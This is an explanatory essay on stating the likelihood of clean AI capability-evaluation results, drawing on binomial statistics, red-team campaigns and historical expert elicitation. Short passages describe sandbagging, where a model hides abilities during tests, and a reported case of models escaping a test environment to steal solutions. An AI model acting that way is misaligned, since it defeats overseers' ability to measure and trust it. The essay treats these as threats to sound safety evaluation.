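# Stating the likelihood of AI capability evaluation results by expert judgement when no sampling model exists

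## What a clean result is worth, and when statistics cannot say

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Developers and outside testers run these evaluations especially for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, helping to design a biological weapon or manipulating people. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and with what precautions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the usual procedure. Evaluators identify how the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, try to get the model to do those tasks, and trigger some protective action if it succeeds. Other evaluations measure people working with the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue for more of these to measure "uplift", the extra ability to cause harm that a user gains from a model over conventional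 tools.

Evaluations often end with a clean result, meaning that the model did not do the dangerous thing being tested. The model may lack the ability, or the ability may be latent, meaning that the model can do it under some realistic conditions but nobody has yet seen it do so. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common type of memory error). When Project Naptime gave the same model better surrounding software, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) use this case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* to argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound.

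Project Naptime practised capability elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance by prompting, tools or further training. In decision analysis, expert elicitation means obtaining probabilities from people by a structured procedure. Engineers and risk analysts use it to put numbers on events for which they have little or no data. An expert assessing a clean result may have to put a probability on the quality of the capability elicitation, among other things.

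Opinions differ on how much a clean result proves. Barnett and Thiergart hold that failing to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that it is absent. The LessWrong essay *dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues that a model that fails such tests is probably safe, and that the hard cases are the models that pass. Both positions depend on how likely the evaluation was to find the capability if it was present, but neither states that likelihood.

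### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule shows exactly where that quantity enters. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood is the probability of the observed result under a given assumption about the model's true ability. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood if the model has the ability divided by the likelihood if it lacks it. A ratio of 1 gives no reason to change one's belief, and the closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the evidence that the ability is absent.

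In an invented example, a developer gives a 20% probability, before the evaluation, that its new model has some dangerous ability. If the model has the ability, the evaluation has an 80% chance of reporting it (the detection probability) and a 20% chance of missing it (the miss probability). If the model lacks the ability, the evaluation still has a 5% chance of reporting it (the false-alarm probability), perhaps because a grader credits a plausible but useless answer. The evaluation does not report the ability, so the result is clean.

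- Prior odds: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25.
- Likelihood ratio of a clean result: 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21.
- Posterior odds: 0.25 × 0.21 = 0.053, which is a probability of 5%.

Of 1,000 models in this position, 200 have the ability and 800 don't. The evaluation gives a clean result for 40 of the models with the ability and 760 of those without it, so 40 of the 800 clean results, or 5%, belong to models that have the ability. If the evaluation had reported the ability instead, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, and the probability that the model has the ability would have risen from 20% to 80%.

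The value of a clean result depends far more on the detection probability than on the false-alarm probability, so long as false alarms are rare. With a detection probability of 50%, a clean result would leave a 12% chance that the model has the ability. With a detection probability of 5%, no higher than the false-alarm probability, the chance would stay at 20%. Raising the false-alarm probability from zero to 10%, with the detection probability at its original value, would raise the chance only from 4.8% to 5.3%.

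This partly settles the disagreement above. In the example, the model is "probably safe" after a clean result, at 95%, but it was already probably safe, at 80%, before anyone ran the test. The evaluation contributes the factor of 0.21, which depends almost entirely on the 80% detection probability.

### When the trials are independent

For some evaluations, statistics supplies the likelihood. What it needs is a sampling model: a rule giving the probability of each possible test result for each true state. The most familiar is the binomial rule for independent trials. Suppose that a model produces a harmful output on any one prompt with probability p, and that the outcome on one prompt has no bearing on the next. The probability of seeing no harmful output in n prompts is then

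(1 − p)^n

and this is the miss probability for a model whose harm rate is p. Nobody's opinion enters into it once p and n are fixed.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the consequences for benchmarks of realistic size. The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. Kaur says that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumptions based on published estimates, but the calculations are easy to check and they hold up.

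Suppose a model produces no harmful output on any of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used adversarial set. The highest harm rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the solution to (1 − p)^520 = 0.05, which is p = 0.57%, or about one in 174. For small p the solution is close to 3/n, where n is the number of prompts. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on medical studies in which nothing went wrong. But a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would also produce a clean result on those 520 prompts 59% of the time. This is consistent with the bound, which excludes only rates that would have made a clean result surprising, and 0.1% is well below it. If an ability matters even at one success in a thousand attempts, a clean result on AdvBench is the expected outcome whether or not the danger exists.

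Kaur's figures show how quickly the position worsens as harm becomes rarer:

| True harm rate | Clean sheet on 520 prompts | Clean sheet on 2,100 prompts | Clean sheet on 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed to hold this below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |

These miss probabilities can be used directly in Bayes' rule. With a 20% prior on a harm rate of 0.1% and 80% on a rate of zero, a clean result on 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.59 and lowers the 20% to 13%. Kaur makes a more demanding comparison, between a given rate and half that rate, on the grounds that safety reports most often claim a halving. For 0.1% against 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and a 20% prior on the higher rate falls only to 16%. For 1% against 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the same prior falls to under 2%.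 Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence, on a logarithmic scale, as a single observed harm.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the same problem as a hypothesis test. The paper is on the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) website, apparently as a workshop contribution, though its page lists no workshop. The evaluator first sets a threshold rate p₀ that is tolerable under policy, then runs n independent trials and tests whether the number of successes, k, is low enough to conclude that the true rate is below p₀. With no successes, the p-value is (1 − p₀)^n, the same binomial expression as before. They also derive a sequential version that lets the evaluator check the running total and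 stop early, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. They provide corrections for testing many abilities at once, because a developer that checks twenty abilities has twenty chances to declare one absent by luck.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these tools to published evaluation data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds that the accompanying policy claims implied. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate. None of the disclosures gave the information about dependence between trials that a reader would need to interpret such a rate. So even where a sampling model exists, developers have rarely reported enough for anyone to use it.

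### Where the sampling model breaks down

The binomial rule assumes independent trials at a constant rate, which real benchmarks don't fully satisfy. Benchmark writers tend to produce families of prompts from a modest number of templates, and a model that refuses one member of a family will tend to refuse the rest. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as a heuristic, but clustering always makes a clean result more likely at a given average rate.

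Even the unit of counting can be unclear. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported four flagged cases among 328 prompts. The evaluators had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that led to at least one flagged response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users would encounter.

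Adaptive testing is a more serious problem than clustering, which statisticians can correct for if they have the data. In a campaign, meaning one complete run of an adaptive evaluation, each probe depends on the answers to earlier ones. A skilled tester notices a half-refusal, rephrases, tries the request in pieces, and follows whatever seems to be working. Kaur's rule is that an expert who sends a hundred probes in this way has run one trial. Zero successes in a hundred independent trials would give an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate, with 95% confidence. By the same formula, zero successes in one trial gives an upper bound of 95%, which rules out very little.

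Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, show that statistical inference can remain valid when testing is adaptive. They treat an audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of wealth and repeatedly bets that the system performs below some threshold on a chosen subgroup of inputs. If no such weak subgroup exists, the auditor's expected wealth never exceeds its starting value, however the auditor picks the subgroups and whenever the auditor stops. The auditor would then reach a wealth of 20 or more at most 5% of the time, so reaching it is good evidence of a real failure. In their experiments, the method sometimes allowed a firm conclusion from as few as 20 observations.

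This works well for showing that a failure exists, but a clean audit is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues separately test the hypothesis that this particular auditor's strategy will eventually find a weak subgroup. Rejecting that hypothesis means that the system passed this audit. It means that the system has no weak subgroup only if the strategy is certain, given a large enough budget, to find one whenever one exists. Zhou and colleagues prove the result under that assumption and warn against broad claims of robustness when the auditor is weak. Their method therefore controls the rate of false accusations without relying on judgement, but concluding from a clean audit that there is no problem still requires a detection probability from another source. A finite budget increases this need because the guarantee holds only in the limit.

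Test tasks are also rarely a random sample from anything. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a model answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, one can predict a similar score on further questions from the same set, but the tasks an attacker would attempt do not come from that set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards body NIST, addresses a milder form of the problem. Executive Gov reports that it separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy over a wider population of similar ones. This helps evaluators who want to know how a model would do on similar questions, but that is usually not what matters when they are assessing a dangerous ability.

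Kaur argues that no number of prompts can close the gap. Suppose the harmful behaviour occurs only in one region of inputs, which the test almost never samples but users or attackers enter constantly. The test will then almost always come back clean, however close the harm rate in use is to 100%. Only an assumption that links the test inputs to the inputs in use can rule this out. Kaur's measurements give some reason to doubt that link, since prompts within two public benchmarks were more than three times as similar to each other as to 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, though, so the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attackers' traffic. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) make the general point that treating a benchmark score as evidence of capability already assumes a theory of what the capability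 is and how it would show itself in a test.

The model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Barnett and Thiergart discuss sandbagging, in which a model recognises an evaluation of, say, hacking ability and deliberately performs badly. A single decision to do this would affect every trial, so a thousand clean trials might contain little more information than ten. Kaur likewise argues, using information theory, that if all the observations pass through one policy that the model adopts when it infers that it is being evaluated, no combination of tests can reveal more than that policy lets through. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes an actual case of models subverting a test, in which OpenAI reported that models in a cyber evaluation escaped their closed testing environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company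 that hosts AI models, to obtain the test solutions. The outcomes are not independent draws at a constant rate whether a model cheats to raise its score, as in that case, or deliberately lowers it, which is the threat to a clean result.

Finally, some findings have no trials to count. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates frontier models, assessed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. One of METR's own reasons for agreeing was the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. That lack of reports is evidence, and it has a likelihood under each hypothesis. For example, one can ask how probable it would be if the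 model did have the ability. But a binomial rule can't give that probability, because the lack of reports is a single observation and not a count from repeated trials.

### Two rates for the whole procedure

Kaur's response to the problem of campaigns is to stop treating the harm rate as a property of the model. What evaluators observe depends on the model together with their procedure, their scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and the way they choose their inputs, and a change to any of these can alter the rate while the model stays the same. Kaur therefore replaces the harm rate with two rates that belong to the procedure as a whole. One, q₁, is the probability that the procedure draws out the harm if the model poses an elevated risk. The other, q₀, is the probability that it does so if the model's risk is acceptable. When the hypotheses are that the model has the ability and that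 it lacks it, these are the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. For n independent repetitions of the procedure, all of them clean, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

The passive benchmark is the special case in which each repetition is one prompt. The invented example has a single campaign (n = 1), with q₁ = 0.80 and q₀ = 0.05, and the formula gives 0.21, the same as the earlier calculation.

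Counting campaigns instead of prompts gives more weight to a skilled tester's clean result. Kaur shows that, with illustrative values of q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one clean campaign provides as much evidence as clean results on roughly 4,400 benchmark prompts when the hypotheses are harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. By the same measure, the single campaign in the invented example is equivalent to about 3,100 prompts. A second clean campaign would lower the probability of the ability from 5% to about 1%, but only if it started from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

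Reporting q₁ alone is not enough. If a procedure draws out harm from 90% of dangerous models and also from 90% of acceptable ones, its failure to draw out harm gives no information about which kind of model was tested. If the rates are 90% and 85%, five clean runs give slightly less evidence than one clean run of the campaign with rates of 90% and 10%. Kaur objects on these grounds to the "attack success rate" that red teams (testers who play the attacker) commonly publish, which corresponds to q₁ alone.

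The new formula needs values for q₁ and q₀ but does not supply them, which makes Kaur's position weaker than the preprint's opening suggests. Kaur argues that the boundary between what an evaluation can and cannot support can be calculated and is not merely a matter of judgement. That is fair for a passive benchmark at an assumed harm rate, but for a campaign someone must supply the two rates first. Kaur would measure q₁ on a reference model known to have the ability, and remarks that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. Even a measured rate will be too high for the model under test if that model hides what it can do and the reference model does not. Kaur considers q₀ even harder to measure, since that requires a model whose risk really is acceptable, and suggests using an upper bound where nobody can estimate it.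 This is tolerable for a clean result, since an upper bound of 10% in the invented example moves the likelihood ratio only from 0.21 to 0.22.

No similar shortcut exists for q₁. A cautious evaluator could put a lower bound on it, but a bound low enough that nobody would dispute it would give the clean result almost no weight. The 80% in the example has to come either from a measurement that carries over to the new model or from a person who knows the evaluation well enough to judge it. Kaur lists structured expert elicitation among the kinds of evidence that still lack a statistical treatment like the one for benchmarks, and says each would need its own model of how the evidence arises.

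## Writing the question the expert is asked

"Would the test have caught it?" is too vague to answer with a probability. If one expert says 80% and another says 50%, they may rate the evaluation differently, or they may have different abilities in mind. Decision analysts guard against this with a clarity test. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact, including future ones, but won't interpret anything, and ask whether the clairvoyant could answer the question as written. "Does the model have dangerous hacking skills?" fails because it doesn't specify which skills count, how reliable they must be or what help the model gets.

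Even experienced people can fail to notice that a question is loosely worded. On 30 August 1969, six senior CIA analysts estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would attack China during September, and their answers ranged from 20% to 85%. Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes the hypothesis variously as a major attack, an attempt to destroy China's nuclear capabilities and a nuclear attack. A conventional offensive across the border would have been a major attack but not a nuclear one. If the analysts' ideas of an attack varied as much as Fisk's wording does, part of the spread came from how they understood the question rather than from their views of Soviet intentions.

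### Defining the ability and the result

For an AI evaluation, the definition of the ability has to state the task, the help available and the success rate. Project Naptime shows why: whether GPT-4 Turbo "could" exploit the buffer overflows depended on its surrounding software and on the number of tries. In the invented example, the developer might write:

- The model has the ability if a skilled team, given a month and no further training of the model, could get it to write a working exploit for a newly discovered software flaw in at least one attempt in ten.
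- The evaluation reports the ability if the evaluators' final report lists at least one exploit as working. Any other outcome is a clean result.
- The evaluators test the version that the developer intends to release, and they have two weeks and the tools in the test plan.

Two people could then read the report and agree on whether the result was clean. Whether the model had the ability is harder to settle, but they could agree that a month's work by a skilled team would settle it. Under these definitions, a model that succeeds on average once in twelve attempts lacks the ability, yet fifty independent attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time. A report on that model would count as a false alarm, so the 5% false-alarm probability is plausible only if few models sit just below the threshold.

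The period a question covers also matters. In late 1973 the CIA began a weekly exercise on whether North Vietnam would launch a major offensive before a fixed date. In its own critique, the CIA (1974) concluded that a moving window, such as the next 90 days, might have been more useful to policymakers, because evidence bears more on the near future than on a distant deadline. A model whose weights never change can still gain abilities as the tools around it improve, so whether it has an ability at release and whether it will have it within a year need separate answers.

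It is less obvious how finely to describe the result. The psychologist Ward Edwards ran into this problem while preparing an experiment on military warning, described in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (Edwards, 1966). Six of the experimenters tried to judge how probable each of 777 fictional reports would be under various hypotheses about war and peace, and found that they couldn't. Under any hypothesis, a report that the cake at a diplomatic reception had candied flowers on it is more probable than a report that the flowers were candied edelweiss, though the kind of flower has no bearing on war. The effect of such detail cancels out in a likelihood ratio, so Edwards asked his participants for ratios instead.

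The exact transcript of a two-week campaign is improbable in advance, whether or not the model has the ability. An expert can instead judge the likelihood of a broad category, such as "clean", or a likelihood ratio. But a category can be too broad. By the definition above, "clean" includes both a campaign in which the model nearly finished an exploit and one in which it made no progress. If the developer thinks the difference matters, it should divide clean results into these two kinds before the campaign starts and get likelihoods for each.

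Making a question more precise can make its answer less useful. Nicholas Schweitzer met this problem when he applied these methods to the Middle East at the CIA, and he warns in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* that recasting a broad question as a set of specific outcomes may simplify it so much that nobody cares about the answer. A developer that asks about one kind of exploit learns little about other kinds of attack.

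Even when the question is well defined, the expert has to form a belief before giving a number. *Belief Assessment*, an article on how decision analysts obtain probabilities, distinguishes the reasoning that forms a belief from the step of attaching a probability to it, and finds that analysts had developed few procedures to support the reasoning. For a clean result, the expert would need at least the test plan, the logs and a description of the tools to judge what the evaluators could have missed.

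### An ability that takes several forms

"Has the ability" covers models that are very different to test. One may write exploits whenever anyone asks, another may do so only with better software, and another may recognise the test and hold back. The miss probability for a model with the ability is therefore an average:

P(clean | ability) = w₁ × P(clean | form 1) + w₂ × P(clean | form 2) + …

The vertical bar means "supposing that". Each weight w is the probability that the ability takes that form, supposing that the model has it. The forms must not overlap, and between them they must cover every way of having the ability, so the weights add up to 1. The 20% in the invented example might arise like this:

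| Form of the ability | Weight | Miss probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appears under ordinary prompting | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Needs better tools than the evaluators start with | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| The model hides it during tests | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| All forms | 100% | | 20% |

The weights are also judgements, and the person who can judge the miss probabilities may not be the right person to judge the weights. A hacking expert may know how often a tester would find the right tools but know little about how often a capable model would hide what it can do. Suppose a colleague accepts every miss probability in the table but prefers weights of 40%, 30% and 30%. The average miss probability is then 35%, and the chance that the model has the ability despite a clean result is 8% instead of 5%.

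A sampling model doesn't remove this problem, because the binomial rule gives the likelihood of a result at each harm rate but not the weight each rate should get. Suppose "the ability" means a harm rate of at least 0.1%. By Kaur's figures, a clean result on 520 prompts has a probability of 59% if the rate is 0.1%, and of 0.5% if the rate is 1%. An evaluator who gives those two rates equal weight gets a miss probability of 30%, and one who favours the lower rate nine to one gets 54%.

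The weights also change as results come in. After one clean campaign, the easily found form accounts for only 15% of the remaining probability that the model has the ability, and the hidden form for 40%. If the model has the ability, a second campaign of the same kind would have an average 46% chance of missing it, even if a new team ran the campaign from scratch. Another clean result would therefore lower the probability of the ability from 5% to 2.5%. Reusing the original 20% chance of a miss would give 1%.

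*Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, a paper that the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick presented in 1970, describes the same effect. In its hypothetical example, a large country moves troops towards a small neighbour's border. The hypothesis of no invasion covers both strong pressure short of war and no serious pressure at all. By the time the troops move, threats and military alerts have already ruled out the second possibility, so the analyst is comparing invasion with strong pressure. Troops would move in either case, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, although in hindsight the troop movements look like an obvious warning.

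One of the hypotheses given to Edwards's participants was a catch-all, "some other major conflict". Participants found it hard to grasp that a report could be very probable under one conflict within the catch-all but improbable under the catch-all as a whole, if that conflict was itself unlikely. Edwards says the experimenters had to explain this at length.

### Which way round to ask

Kaur's objection to publishing a detection rate without a false-alarm rate also applies to judged likelihoods. Schocken's *Ratio-Scale Elicitation of Degrees of Support* is about building diagnostic software from experts' judgements. Schocken argues that asking only how strongly a clue supports the suspected diagnosis collects half of the information needed, and that software built on such answers will overestimate that diagnosis.

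Psychologists use the term "pseudodiagnosticity" for this neglect of the alternative. In a 1979 experiment, Michael Doherty and colleagues asked people which of two islands a pot had come from. Participants could look up how common the pot's features were on each island, but most looked up several features on one island instead of comparing both islands on the same feature. An evaluator makes the same mistake by treating an initial refusal as suspicious because capable models often refuse at first, without asking how often incapable models do.

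Analysts usually ask the expert how probable the evaluation result is if the model has the ability and if it lacks it, rather than how probable the ability is given the result. Schocken's reason is that experts know more about how causes produce their effects than about how to diagnose causes from effects. A person who has run many evaluations knows how testers get stuck, how graders make mistakes and how much difference better tools make, all of which affect what an evaluation would report if the ability were there. To say how probable the ability is after a clean result, the same person would also need a prior, which may depend on the model's size, its training data and what similar models can do. Asking for the probability of the result given the ability keeps the two kinds of knowledge separate, so people who disagree about the prior may still agree about the test.

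The two probabilities sound alike, and people mix them up. In the invented example, with 1,000 models, they are:

| Question | Count | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| If the model has the ability, how probable is a clean result? | 40 of 200 | 20% |
| If the result is clean, how probable is it that the model has the ability? | 40 of 800 | 5% |
| If the model lacks the ability, how probable is a clean result? | 760 of 800 | 95% |
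| If the result is clean, how probable is it that the model lacks the ability? | 760 of 800 | 95% |

Someone who hears that the evaluation misses 20% of capable models, and concludes that this model has a 20% chance of being capable, has mistaken the answer to the first question for the answer to the second. Psychologists call this the inverse fallacy. In *The inverse fallacy*, Villejoubert and Mandel (2002) gave 45 people a series of problems asking how likely a hypothesis was to be true, and how likely it was to be false, given the same data. These two answers should add up to 100%, but the inverse probabilities, those of the data under each hypothesis, need not. The inverse probabilities predicted both how far people's answers strayed from Bayes' rule and how far their totals strayed from 100%.

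Asking the expert for both the chance that the model has the ability and the chance that it doesn't can expose this fallacy, because the two should add up to 100%. In the invented example, a person who commits the fallacy would answer 20% and 95%, a total of 115%. Asking only for the chance that the model lacks the ability would not expose the mistake, because the correct answer is also 95%.

Here the fallacy leads to too much caution, because it gives a 20% chance that the model has the ability when the correct figure is 5%. If the prior were 80%, the same clean result would leave a 46% chance, but someone making this mistake would still say 20%. The error is most dangerous when there was already good reason to suspect the model of having the ability.

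People also make mistakes when they have the right likelihoods and only need to combine them. Edwards and Lawrence Phillips told participants that each of several bags held 1,000 poker chips, with a 60–40 majority of either blue or red, then drew chips with replacement from a randomly chosen bag. After every draw, they asked how probable it was that the bag was mostly blue. When blue led red by 25 chips, the correct answer was above 99.99%, but participants said 80–90%. In a harder task with four hypotheses, people saw the prior probabilities and the likelihoods and still answered 50–75% where Bayes' rule gives 95%. People revised their probabilities too little, a tendency Edwards called conservatism.

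People can also update too much. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (Navarrete and Mandel, 2016) describes two waves of research. Edwards's wave found that people updated too little. A second wave, led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, found that people often ignored prior probabilities altogether, which can make them update too much. In the invented example, someone who ignored the 20% prior and treated both hypotheses as equally likely would say 17% after a clean result. Both lines of research support leaving the multiplication to a calculator.

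### Letting a machine do the multiplication

Edwards built this division of labour into his Probabilistic Information Processing system, or PIP. People judge a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence, and a computer multiplies the ratios to update the odds. The people never have to state how probable they think the hypotheses are.

*Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) describes a large test of the idea. Edwards's earlier report gives the details. Thirty-four students, chosen for their high scores on a difficult two-hour exam, learned the invented history of a world in 1975. They then read 18 sets of 60 intelligence reports and compared each of five possible wars with continued peace. One group gave likelihood ratios, which a computer combined. The other groups combined the evidence in their heads and stated odds, probabilities or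 fair prices for insurance against each war.

All four groups broadly agreed on which way the evidence pointed, but PIP gave much more extreme odds. When PIP gave odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a war, the group that stated odds directly gave only 4 to 1, and the insurance group, which was meant to resemble ordinary intelligence practice, gave 1.9 to 1. The experimenters had made up the reports, so no correct odds existed, and the result shows only that PIP was less cautious, although Edwards described it as at least twice as efficient as its nearest competitor. A smaller experiment with letter pairs provides better evidence because the team could calculate the right answers. PIP came far closer to them than direct judgement did, sometimes overshooting and sometimes falling short.

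In a follow-up with eleven of the students, six could see the system's current odds as they judged each likelihood ratio, and five could not. On a logarithmic scale, the evidence moved the first group's conclusions only about 65% as far as the second group's, which suggests that the students who saw the odds were adjusting their ratios to get odds they liked. Although the groups were tiny, an expert should judge a miss probability without seeing how it affects the final answer, because this precaution takes little effort.

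The CIA had started to study such methods by 1967, and its trials used working analysts and real events. In September 1969, the six analysts in Fisk's experiment listed each week's relevant events and judged how probable each event was if a Soviet attack was coming and if it was not. They also stated the probability of an attack directly. For five of the six, the probability calculated from their judgements about events was always lower than the one they stated directly. No attack came, so the calculation did better for those five, but so would any method that lowered their estimates. The sixth, Analyst B, had started at 85%, and his calculated probability was always higher than his direct estimate.

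The Vietnam exercise ended in June 1974 without a major offensive, and the CIA's critique acknowledges that the exercise therefore could not show whether the method would have given early warning. The critique did find that the analysts' own opinions trailed the calculation by a week or two, and took this as support for Edwards's claim of conservatism. The lag might equally mean that the analysts got used to the numbers they saw each week. Schweitzer reports that a similar series on the Middle East, which ran from 1974 to 1976, also correctly predicted that nothing would happen. The feared event did not occur in any of these live trials, so they cannot show how often the method would have missed one.

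The trials did record why people disagreed. Analyst B thought the Soviet premier's visit to Peking was irrelevant to the chance of war, while Analyst E thought it was a strong sign of peace. Fisk calls the method a kind of accounting system because it lets readers find and question such differences. But Schweitzer found that when the published graphs identified each analyst's calculated line, a few analysts chose their likelihoods to steer their own lines. After he moved the analysts' names to a separate chart of personal hunches, the problem almost disappeared.

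The CIA's analysts also had trouble with periods when no events were reported, which are the closest parallel to a clean result. Intelligence reports seldom mention that nothing happened, so in quiet weeks the Vietnam analysts had nothing to rate and their estimates did not change, even when the lack of events might have been informative. Schweitzer's remedy was to ask "How likely is it that only these events would occur (and be seen)" under each hypothesis. The words in brackets matter for a clean result because a model may succeed during a campaign without any grader noticing.

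### One-off evidence in political science

Political scientists have since applied the same approach to history. In process tracing, a researcher explains a single case, such as one country's tax reform, from documents, interviews and the order of events. None of this evidence comes from repeated trials. *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) sets out steps for assigning likelihoods to it. The researcher supposes that each explanation is true in turn, judges how expected the evidence would be, and combines the resulting ratios. An appendix applies these steps to Fairfield's earlier study of taxing economic elites in unequal democracies. Fairfield and Charman concede that nobody can specify such probabilities unambiguously, and see the main benefits as showing where scholars disagree and training their intuition. Fisk had reached much the same view of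 the CIA's experiment.

The political scientist Sherry Zaks argued in 2021 that the method, as researchers then practised it, introduced more bias than it corrected. One dispute was over the requirement that hypotheses be mutually exclusive. Explanations in social science often overlap, and a likelihood ratio is the wrong measure when both explanations can be true. The CIA had run into this problem in its Middle East series, where Schweitzer admitted that his four scenarios might overlap but treated them as exclusive so that he could do the calculation.

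Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied that the critics had misunderstood the requirement that hypotheses exclude each other. Their example is a murder with two suspects. "Adam was involved" and "Bertrand was involved" can both be true, so they define three hypotheses that do exclude each other: Adam acted alone, Bertrand acted alone, or Bertrand lured the victim and Adam committed the murder. A sighting of Adam's car near the scene would count against Bertrand having acted alone but do little to distinguish the two hypotheses that involve Adam.

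This answers the objection about overlap, but the researcher still has to list every serious combination. The three hypotheses omit the possibility that Adam lured the victim and Bertrand committed the murder, which might matter unless other facts exclude it. An evaluator avoids this problem when the hypotheses are "has the ability" and "lacks the ability", because by definition they exclude each other and cover every case. The problem returns when the evaluator lists the forms that the ability can take. A model may both need better tools and hide what it can do, but the table of forms above allows it only one row.

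### Stating the revised belief directly

Not everyone accepts that a change of mind should pass through likelihoods. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey pointed out that experience often changes how probable something seems without making anything certain. Suppose that someone hears only a vague summary of the evaluation in the invented example, and is 90% sure that it means a clean result. Jeffrey's rule averages over the two possibilities:

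new P(ability) = P(ability | clean) × new P(clean) + P(ability | reported) × new P(reported)

With the figures in the example, this is 5% × 0.9 + 80% × 0.1 = 12.5%. The person states the 90% directly and does not have to judge how probable the wording of the summary would have been under each hypothesis. The rule works only if the summary gives no information about the ability beyond what it gives about the result. If it also mentioned that the evaluators had run out of time, the 5% would no longer apply.

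Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, who analysed Jeffrey's rule in 1982, gave an example in which the direct judgement is clearly more natural. A listener knows that one of two famous actors is about to read Shakespeare on the radio, hears the voice, and becomes fairly sure which one it is. The listener recognises the voice without working through a list of vocal features, and could not give a likelihood for each. A tester who has spent two weeks with a model may be in a similar position. Asking them to assign a likelihood to every half-refusal could produce numbers less reliable than their overall impression.

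Zlotnick also recommended a direct judgement because some evidence influences the hypothesis instead of resulting from it. In 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba. An analyst who mechanically asked whether such warnings were more probable if missiles were coming would say yes and raise the probability of missiles, although Kennedy meant the warnings to lower it. A developer's decision to remove hacking material from a model's training data is similar evidence, because it affects whether the model acquires the ability. Zlotnick would have the analyst suppose the odds were even before the news and state what they would be afterwards. The revised odds then equal the likelihood ratio, which the computer can use as usual. For the clean result in the invented example, a consistent expert would start from even odds and give a 17% probability that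 the model has the ability.

The direct approach no longer separates the test from the prior, and it requires the person to combine the two, which Edwards's participants did badly. Someone who revises too conservatively would stay too worried after a clean result and not become worried enough after a reported success. But one can still calculate the detection probability that a direct statement implies. If a tester starts at 20%, accepts the 5% false-alarm probability and says after a clean campaign that there is a 1% chance that the model has the ability, the implied likelihood ratio is 0.04 and the implied detection probability is 96%. The developer can then ask the tester whether the campaign would have found the ability in 96 of every 100 models that had it.

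## Obtaining, checking and combining the numbers

A tester who has to answer such a question on the spot will probably give the first plausible number they think of. Decision analysts try to get a better number by interviewing experts according to a set procedure. *Probability elicitation for belief networks* (Renooij, 2001) divides this procedure into five stages: choosing and motivating the experts, training them, preparing the questions, asking the questions and recording the answers, and checking the results. A facilitator, who must understand probability judgements but need not understand hacking, leads the experts through these stages.

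### A session for one detection probability

Suppose the developer in the invented example has defined the ability and the result, and now wants a detection probability for its two-week campaign. It needs people who know different ways the campaign could succeed or fail, such as someone who writes exploits, someone who has done capability elicitation on similar models and someone who studies models that hide what they can do. Renooij mentions research that puts the best number of experts at around three. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, recommends four to eight. He also advises against inviting anyone who would naturally defer to another member, and suggests asking an eminent expert with fixed opinions to send them in writing.

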